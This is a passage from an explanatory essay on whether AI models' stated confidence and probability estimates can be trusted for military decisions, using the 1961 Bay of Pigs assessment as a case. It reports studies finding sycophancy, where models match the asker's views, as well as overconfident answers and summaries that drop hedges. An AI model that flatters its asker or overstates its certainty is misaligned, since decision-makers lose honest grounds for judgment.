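Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested a task closer to Gray's, in which the writer already has a probability and must put it into words. They gave nine models sets of simulated predictions on topics including floods, cancer and restaurants, and had them choose one of seven phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose the same phrase every time it saw the same predictions, and its choices were on average within 8 points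 of the values in published expert scales. Most of the others were off by 24 to 41 points and tended to overstate the likelihood.

The weaker models in this experiment tended to make events sound likelier, while Petridis and his co-authors found a bias that would make events sound less likely. A reader can't correct for both errors with one rule, but both were small for the strongest models. An official who gave one of the strongest models Gray's 30 percent and a fixed list of phrases would probably get a phrase with roughly the right meaning.

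The result is less reassuring when a model chooses its own hedges while answering a question. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, the source of the 51 percent figure for "fair chance", also examined how OpenAI's older GPT-4o used such phrases in answers to science questions. The researchers used which answers were correct to estimate the probability that best fitted each phrase. "Very likely" came out at about 36 percent, while people take it to mean 85 percent, and "almost certain" came out at 68, against 92 for people. "Likely" came out at exactly zero, though almost certainly not every answer containing the word was wrong. The method probably stretches the scale or had too few examples of some phrases, so the exact values deserve little weight. Even so, it is a bad sign that "very likely" scored lower than "I think", which came out at 71 percent.

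### Whether the wording reflects internal confidence

Even if a model used "probably" in its own way, a regular reader could learn what it meant, as long as the word always reflected the same level of internal confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this consistency in 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They used repeated answers to estimate the average internal confidence behind each phrase on one set, then checked how well that average predicted the model's confidence on other sets.

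The prediction was off by 8 to 16 points on new questions of the same kind, depending on the model, and by 12 to 29 points on different kinds of questions. The error rose from 11 points to 26 for GPT-5, but only from 8 to 12 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone who had learned what "probably" meant in GPT-5's answers on one subject would have to learn it again for another.

The models ranked their phrases fairly consistently from one subject to another, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the average correlation between the rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A hedge from these models shows lower confidence than usual, but the choice of hedge adds little information.

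Many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and readers may take the hesitations in them for real doubt. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary models with versions trained to reason at length. On graduate-level science questions, this training cut the decisiveness of one small Qwen model's language from 0.96 to 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. The trained version questioned and corrected itself more often in writing, but its internal confidence, measured from its hidden calculations, hardly changed, going from 0.91 to 0.93.

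This study also casts doubt on the idea that a model, like Gray, has one private estimate. The researchers measured internal confidence using token probabilities, the model's hidden calculations and repeated sampling. Across whole answers, the decisiveness of the wording correlated at 0.63 with confidence derived from token probabilities, but at only 0.10 with confidence derived from repeated sampling. Whether a model's wording accurately reflects its internal confidence therefore depends partly on how researchers measure that confidence. Gani and colleagues tested open models with up to 671 billion parameters, but not the leading commercial ones.

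Training can narrow the gap. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, observed that models often give different answers to the same question without hedging any of them. They trained models on examples whose hedges matched how much the answers varied, and the models learned to hedge accordingly without changing their answers.

### Whether the stated number is right

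For most users, it matters more whether answers a model gives with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. The best recent models do well on short questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and asked for a percentage with every answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest average Brier scores, both 0.103. A person who answered the same questions with internet access and one minute for each scored 0.105. Random guesses with 25 percent confidence would have scored 0.1875.

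One volunteer is a weak human benchmark. Five of the models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was among the newest Google models tested. A reader who doesn't know which model produced a percentage therefore knows little about how far to trust it.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested more recent models on reading charts and tables, with questions that needed only one or two steps.

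| Model | Average stated confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol (OpenAI) | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 89.9% | 96.1% |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Grok-4.6 (xAI) | 88.7% | 94.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro (Google) | 97.8% | 84.3% |

Only Gemini's stated confidence was much higher than its accuracy, and four of the other models stated too little confidence. But a model's average confidence can match its accuracy even if it is no less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, and that seems to have happened on harder work. Sánchez gave models 41 questions about an invented collection of financial documents. They answered 83 to 89 percent correctly when the folder held only the relevant documents, and 68 to 81 percent when it held the whole collection. On questions that needed five linked look-ups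 in the full collection, they answered 38 to 71 percent correctly. According to Sánchez, the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong.

The sample is small, and Sánchez warns that some of his conclusions depend on how he graded the answers. Still, judging a military plan is much more like searching the full folder than like reading a chart. The February assessment rested on a chain of judgments, and a model that is well calibrated on single steps can be badly overconfident about the whole chain.

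A model's highest confidence ratings may be more reliable than its others. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) measured the gap between confidence and accuracy on proof problems. GPT-5.2's gap averaged 12 points but was less than one point at its highest confidence level. Gemini 3.1's gap also averaged 12 points, and it was just as wide when the model was most confident. "Nearly certain" is therefore much more reliable from GPT-5.2 than from Gemini 3.1, but readers can't tell that from the wording alone.

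### What readers infer

Steyvers and his co-authors found that people overestimate how reliable a model's answers are, at least on hard questions outside their own field. Across the two main experiments, 301 Americans judged answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all of which have since been replaced. Participants saw the models' explanations but not their internal probabilities.

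The researchers measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones by calculating the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 50 percent means no ability to tell them apart. The models' internal probabilities scored 75 to 78 percent, while people who read the ordinary explanations scored 59 or 60 percent. The internal probabilities contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but little of it reached readers.

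In a second experiment, the researchers varied how sure the explanations sounded and how long they were. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. People trusted the long explanations more, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The two detailed annexes behind the February assessment's "fair chance" may have had a similar effect, though no record shows that their length influenced readers.

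Readers did respond to hedges, rating answers that began "I am not sure" lowest, "I am somewhat sure" higher, and "I am sure" highest. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates were much closer to the truth. Readers' own answers to the questions did not become more accurate, however. They knew better when to doubt the model, but they had no knowledge of their own to fall back on. Kennedy would have been in a stronger position, because he could have sent the plan back or asked someone else.

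More recent work also suggests that readers can't spot errors in fluent text. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants gave correct chatbot answers an average accuracy rating of 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62. The answers came with signs of high or low confidence, such as a label or a percentage, but the researchers attached both kinds to correct and incorrect answers alike, so the signs could not help anyone find the errors.

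A conversation may be more persuasive than a written answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people discussed factual questions with a human or a language model that argued for a particular answer, sometimes a false one. Participants began about 90 percent confident, although the researchers had picked questions so that only half of their initial answers were right. The models changed people's minds more often than the human persuaders did. Humans were significantly more persuasive when they argued for the truth, but the same difference for the models fell just short of statistical significance. Bissell had a similar advantage in 1961, when he answered Kennedy's questions in person while the Chiefs' reservations stayed on paper.

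### What survives a summary

As people summarized the Chiefs' "fair chance" assessment, they dropped its conditions. Officials now often ask language models to write such summaries. The best evidence on whether these models keep qualifications comes from medicine, where "possible pneumonia" and "pneumonia" can lead to different treatment.

For *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) collected 1,200 extracts from hospital notes and pathology reports and marked 9,184 places where the writer indicated how certain a finding was. They had three AI models summarize the extracts for other clinicians and rewrite them for patients. In half the trials, they also told the models to keep uncertain statements uncertain. The table shows the results for the summaries, counting only findings they still mentioned.

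| Model | Kept the original certainty: plain request | With the instruction | Became a definite statement: plain request | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 63% | 42% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 63% | 38% | 24% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44% | 56% | 38% | 29% |

After a plain request, the models turned about 40 percent of the findings into definite statements and made only about 2 percent more doubtful than in the original. They did worse when rewriting for patients, keeping the original level of certainty in only 34 to 39 percent of cases. The summaries also left out about half of the findings.

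These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. About a third of the marked phrases were firm denials such as "no evidence of", so the scores measure more than the loss of doubt. A program marked the phrases, and when two of the researchers checked a sample, 82 percent of the markings were right. All three models date from 2025 and none was its maker's strongest, so today's leading models may do better.

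The models could recognize doubt when asked about it directly. When Du and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash single sentences, it correctly classified how certain 78 percent of them were. But it still dropped hedges from its summaries, apparently because leaving them out better fits a request for a short, clear text. Telling it to keep them helped but did not solve the problem.

Hedges are also easier to keep than conditions. "Possible" is one word next to the finding it qualifies, whereas the Chiefs put their condition about an uprising in a different paragraph from the "fair chance". Du and his co-authors did not test whether models keep a condition stated in a different paragraph, but models that so often drop a word next to the finding seem unlikely to do better with a condition further away.

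### Getting a number by asking

Current AI systems have one clear advantage over the staff of 1961 because they will give a number to anyone who asks. A president could ask a language model for a percentage, ask again assuming no uprising, and ask ten more times to see whether the answers stayed consistent. In the *ConfidenceBench* tests, the Anthropic models and the newer Google models almost never refused to give an answer with a percentage. Most of the other models' refusals concerned copyright, because some questions asked for words from published books.

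This willingness can hide how little a model knows about a case. Researchers who study forecasting often insist on a number, and a prompt in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) requires one "under all circumstances". A model that can't answer must "pick the base rate", meaning how often such things happen in general. That is a sensible fallback, but the result looks exactly like an estimate based on the details of the case. Gray's officers, by contrast, showed a gap in their knowledge by writing "unknown" beside popular support.

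The same researchers used a second prompt that asks the model how confident it is in its own probability, which could expose a poorly supported number. A numerical answer is safer than a verbal one. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues asked nine models to describe in words how firm a prediction was, rather than how likely the event was, all nine relied on a few middling phrases such as "somewhat certain". Even GPT-5.4, which had scored 0.96 out of 1 for describing likelihood, scored only 0.37 for firmness. That rose to 0.57 when the researchers measured firmness by how widely the predictions varied.

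## What leaders should ask of a machine estimate of military success

American commands already use AI to draft and compare military plans, but there seems to be no public record of a planning system giving a commander or a president a probability that an operation will succeed.

The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, announced the Thunderforge project in March 2025. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the military wanted software that could draft operation plans, wargame the alternatives automatically, and compare their advantages, disadvantages and risks. Gray's officers did much the same by hand when they listed the factors for and against the Trinidad plan without weighing them.

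The Army's research laboratory has built an experimental system, COA-GPT, and tried it at Fort Irwin in California in July 2026. It generates and compares courses of action, the military's term for different ways of carrying out a mission. It is meant to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that comes closer to a forecast. It ranks a battalion's possible moves by how each is expected to turn out, though that is a much narrower question than whether a government will fall.

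Most of the published results are about speed. In a 2025 Air Force exercise, human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three plans for striking a set of targets, and AI programs worked about 400 times faster. But some of the AI plans would not have worked, according to a general's briefing that Freedberg reported in *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*.

Some people expect these systems to produce probabilities. Scale AI, a company working on Thunderforge, has described future AI agents that would run millions of simulations to "maximize the probability of victory". Classified systems may already give such figures. But *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) defines a military decision support system by six functions, and estimating an operation's chance of success is not one of them.

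The closest known parallel to Kennedy's position came in December 2025, when President Donald Trump asked an ordinary chatbot, Elon Musk's Grok, how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their leader, Nicolás Maduro. An official who was present told *Time* that Grok replied that Maduro was deeply unpopular and many Venezuelans would likely celebrate. American forces seized Maduro the next month, and crowds celebrated. Trump came away thinking Grok was ingenious, according to a passage quoted in *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026).

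This account of the conversation comes from one unnamed official, and it doesn't establish that Grok's answer affected the decision. Grok was right about how people would feel, which is what Trump had asked. But Tomazin (2026) pointed out in *Jaw-Dropping Way Trump, 80, Got Talked Into a War Is Leaked* that Venezuela had still not held free elections nine months later. Trump would have had to ask a separate question to learn what was likely to follow the celebrations.

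### How well AI systems forecast

On ordinary questions about world events, AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, so two equally good teams would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

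The result applies to the best bots working together. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. A leader who consults whichever model is available, or averages many models, should expect worse forecasts than the best bots produced together. The shortfall may be shrinking, since *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind the specialized forecasting systems.

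The questions are also very different from the one the Joint Chiefs faced. A typical question on Metaculus asks how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. A forecaster can start from years of earlier figures, and the answer arrives within months and nobody disputes it. A secret landing by exiles has few precedents, and a bot would have no prediction market or newspaper discussion to consult.

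A forecaster can be well calibrated overall and still be badly wrong about a small group of unusual events. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 events a 30 percent chance. Of these, 990 are routine, and 297 of them happen. The other ten are landings, and one succeeds. In total, 298 of the 1,000 events happen, so the model's record looks almost perfect even though its estimate for the landings was three times their actual success rate.

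Human forecasts show a similar pattern. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. Overall, events occurred about as often as the forecasts implied, but in some highly consequential areas the forecasts were consistently too high or too low.

A leader can't judge a model by its record on landings alone, because no country carries out even 20 similar landings, and 20 might not be enough to tell a 30 percent chance from a 50 percent chance. If a model correctly gave each of 20 landings a 30 percent chance, about six should succeed, but any number from two to ten would be unsurprising. Ten successes would also be the expected result if the true chance were 50 percent.

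Forecasters also have trouble with developments that have no close precedent. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI then solved one. One such miss doesn't discredit a 5 percent forecast, but Alexander reports that such forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. A president considering an unusual operation should at least ask which past cases the model's estimate is based on and how similar they are to the operation.

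### The February assessment, rewritten

Gray's officers could have given Kennedy a much more useful estimate from the same evidence. In this version, the 30 percent is Gray's private figure, though he may have defined success differently. The other percentages are invented for illustration.

| Item | What the estimate could have contained |
|---|---|
| Plan version | The Trinidad plan as the CIA briefed it on 31 January 1961, with 826 men landing on 5 March after a day of air strikes |
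| Initial success | The brigade still holds the beachhead and airstrip on 9 March: 60% |
| Ultimate success | Castro no longer governs Cuba on 5 September: 30% |
| Conditions for initial success | 80% with surprise, 20% without it |
| Conditions for ultimate success, if the beachhead holds | 80% with a large uprising, 5% without one |
| Assumption about American forces | None fight, whatever happens to the brigade |
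| Evidence seen | One CIA briefing, and the Joint Staff's own study of the coast and of Castro's response times |
| Evidence not seen | The brigade itself, a practice landing, and any independent study of whether Cubans would join an invasion |
| Void if | The site, date or air strikes change, the plan leaks, or Castro turns out to have jets or ground-to-air missiles |

The probabilities have to be consistent. If the chance of surprise is two in three, the chance of initial success is (2/3 × 0.8) + (1/3 × 0.2) = 0.6. If a brigade that holds its beachhead has a 60 percent chance of setting off a large uprising, its chance of then bringing Castro down is (0.6 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 0.05) = 0.5. Multiplying 0.6 by 0.5 gives the 30 percent. This calculation leaves out the possibility that guerrillas from a lost beachhead would bring Castro down later.

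The officers had the least basis for judging the chance of an uprising, which they had classed as unknown. In the rewritten version, raising that chance from 20 to 80 percent raises the overall chance of success from 12 to 39 percent. If an uprising were certain, the chance of success would still be only 48 percent, so on these numbers even the most hopeful exile leader should have expected failure.

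Separate odds for initial and ultimate success also show when improving one would reduce the other. In Annex B, which the State Department published with the assessment, the officers warned that wholesale bombing would tend to unite Cubans behind Castro, especially if many people died. Suppose that heavier bombing raised the chance of holding the beachhead from 60 to 75 percent but cut the chance of an uprising from 60 to 30 percent. A planner who considered only the landing would recommend the heavier bombing, even though it would lower the overall chance of success from 30 percent to about 21.

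The American war against Iran that began in February 2026 is a recent example of the difference. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces, with the help of an AI-enabled system called Maven, struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Nearly nine months after it began, the war had produced no conclusive victory. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that such systems do not address whether more and faster strikes lead to strategic success, and that leaders had confused the two. An AI system could predict very accurately which buildings a strike will destroy without providing any useful information about whether the enemy will give up.

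### Keeping the estimate up to date

A machine would have been most useful to Kennedy when the plan changed and nobody revised the February estimate. A model given the rewritten assessment and the calculations behind it could have produced a new figure within minutes of each change.

With the inspectors' estimate of a 15 percent chance of surprise, the chance of initial success would have fallen to (0.15 × 0.8) + (0.85 × 0.2) = 29 percent, and the overall chance to 14.5 percent. If the move to the Zapata swamp had also cut the chance of an uprising to 20 percent, the overall chance would have been about 6 percent. These figures still depend on invented numbers, but they show how two changes that each seemed manageable could have reduced a modest chance to a very small one.

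For each new version, a leader should ask what has changed since the last estimate and how far each change moved the odds. A new overall estimate is not enough, because a model may give a slightly different number each time even when nothing has changed.

All of these are conditional forecasts, such as the chance that Castro falls if there is an uprising. They matter most to a president, but they are among the forecasts on which AI systems are least proven. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The researchers expected gradual improvement and still thought the systems were worse than the best human forecasters at such questions, but they had not yet tested the current systems.

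A correct conditional forecast can also mislead the person making the decision. Suppose the Cuban resistance to Castro is equally likely to be strong or weak, and a landing has a 50 percent chance of success if it is strong and a 10 percent chance if it is weak. An outside forecaster expects the president to learn more before deciding, and to approve the landing 80 percent of the time if the resistance is strong and 20 percent of the time if it is weak. When asked "If the president approves the landing, will it succeed?", the forecaster should answer 42 percent, because approval would be a sign that the resistance is strong. But if the president approves the landing today, without learning anything more, its chance of success is 30 percent.

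A leader should ask for the chance of success if the order went out now, on present knowledge. It is hard to test whether AI systems can answer such questions, because nobody can rerun history with one decision changed. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing them with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on. The game may not closely resemble the collapse of a real government, but it lets researchers check answers about cause and effect.

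### What the model has read

A machine estimate depends on the planners, as a human one does, if they supply the documents. A language model given the CIA briefing that Gray's officers relied on would probably have detected that the brigade had more aircraft than pilots and that its listed parts did not add up to the stated total. It could not have accounted for the CIA project officer's doubts about the Cuban pilots unless someone had given it his memorandum.

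If ten models read the same briefing and all answer 60 percent, their agreement suggests that they interpret it the same way, but the briefing may still be wrong. Leaders would learn more by giving one model the planners' file and another the intelligence analysts' file, then asking why the estimates differ. In 1961, this would have exposed the conflict between the CIA planners' confidence and the doubts of the agency's analysts that Cubans would revolt.

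Modern commands also have trouble giving a model their own information. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco studied two military processes, ammunition supply and the planning of air sorties, and found that the main obstacle was access to data, much of which exists only in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. A model that can't read a logistics officer's spreadsheet can still produce a percentage, even though it may have less information about the supply ships than the officer does.

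The percentage alone does not show whether the model failed to open a file, and that file might be the only independent study of whether people will revolt. The officials who run the model should ask it to list everything it tried and failed to open, and compare that list with the computer's log.

### Asking until the answer is welcome

A general would embarrass himself by asking his staff for the odds ten times in an afternoon, but anyone can ask a model ten times in private and show a colleague only the highest answer. If the model's answers average 30 percent with a standard deviation of 8 points, the highest of ten will average about 42 percent, so a person could make a poor chance look fair without making up a number.

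Planning systems can produce the same error without anyone intending it. If a system generates 1,000 plans, each with a true 30 percent chance of success, and its estimates contain random errors, the plan with the highest estimate could be rated at about 56 percent, though it is no better than the rest. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. A fresh estimate of that plan, by a model or person who took no part in choosing it, would remove most of the exaggeration if the errors were random. It wouldn't help if the planners had given every model the same false figure for the enemy's aircraft.

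Kennedy's revisions involved some of the same risk. He sent the plan back several times, and each time its sponsors had another chance to find a version that sounded acceptable. With a machine to estimate the odds, they could have tried hundreds of versions before the next meeting.

Models also tend to agree with the person asking. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found this in all five AI assistants they tested. They traced it partly to training, because people who rate a model's answers are more likely to prefer those that match their own views. Companies have replaced those assistants several times since, so the experiment does not show how strong the tendency is today. But a president's opinions are unusually well known, and a model may pick them up from the news even if the question is neutral.

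An aide could easily test whether a model's estimate depends on who is asking by posing the same question in two new conversations, once as a supporter of the plan and once as an opponent. If the model gives the supporter 45 percent and the opponent 25, the asker's position heavily affects the estimate. Someone other than the planners should run these tests, set the wording in advance, keep every answer, and report the median and the spread.

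### Too much trust and too little

Experienced officials may be especially likely to ignore good advice. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm Appreciation* that ordinary people gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. National security professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

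Other people trust machines too readily. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a person or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI tended slightly to distrust it. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance leveled off among the most knowledgeable. A newly elected president who has used a chatbot for a few months could easily belong to the overconfident group, though neither experiment involved a decision about war.

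Time pressure makes people more likely to trust a machine too much. On the first day of the Iran war, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The Pentagon has not released its findings, but O'Connor summarizes accounts that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Feldstein told him that operators had very little time to check the targets the systems recommended. A president deciding whether to invade usually has weeks, and so has much less excuse for not checking.

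As a precaution, advisers can write down their own odds before they see the machine's. If an adviser has written 20 percent and the model then gives 50, the advisers can discuss that specific gap, and the one who wrote 20 can't pretend afterward to have agreed all along. Kennedy's advisers never had to write down their odds, so he could not see how much their estimates differed.

### Who answers for the estimate

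A leader should be able to call in one named person who is responsible for the estimate. That person need not have calculated it, but should have defined success, chosen which documents the model received, and read the answers the leader did not see. He or she should be ready to say "I would put it lower, and this is why", and should brief the leader in person. In 1961 Gray had the private figure and the doubts, but Kennedy heard about the assessment from Bissell, who wanted the landing approved.

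Like an officer, a model can answer follow-up questions, and at any hour, but it may give a different explanation each time. An officer can refuse to sign a forecast, and one who signs risks his career and reputation if the brigade is destroyed. That risk, which a model doesn't face, gives him a reason to find out whether the pilots can fly.

Someone also has to check the estimate afterward. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies more in whether anyone checks the answer later than in whether a person or a machine decides. Checking is much easier when the forecast has a named author, a date and a clear definition of success. Gray's private odds came out too late for anyone to learn from them.

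The most serious objection to naming an author is that this person may be a scapegoat. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. A colonel who has ten minutes to sign a model's estimate is in that position. Naming an author is fair only if that person has enough time and access to challenge the estimate, and can withhold it without ruining their career.

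Being answerable for an estimate can also make people vague. The Chiefs had reputations to protect, and no outcome could prove "fair chance" wrong. A named author will feel the same temptation. Requiring a percentage, a date and a definition makes it harder to be vague, but a cautious officer could still put every plan at 50 percent. Only a record of many forecasts would expose that habit, and few officers will make enough of them about major operations.

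A third objection is that people may make a good forecast worse. If the best systems already match professional forecasters, an officer who adjusts every machine estimate toward his own opinion could make it less accurate, as the national security professionals did by discounting the algorithm. The leader should see both the model's estimate and the officer's, with the officer's reasons for any difference. Over time, leaders could use the record to see whose adjustments helped.

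Some military writers also think this kind of supervision is too slow. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, a research center at the National Defense University, has published an argument for exercising human authority "at machine speed" instead of through older forms of human involvement. That may be necessary for shooting down a missile, but it has little bearing on a landing that takes months to prepare.

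Pentagon staffs may have time to settle these rules before they depend on machine estimates. Canter (2026) reports in *Automating the Action Officer* that the officers who draft and circulate papers there, Gray's successors, have seen little sign of a revolution in office automation. But a president can ask a chatbot for the odds himself without waiting for the Pentagon to adopt anything. No officer would then have chosen the definition of success or checked the material the model used, and only the president could be held accountable for the estimate.
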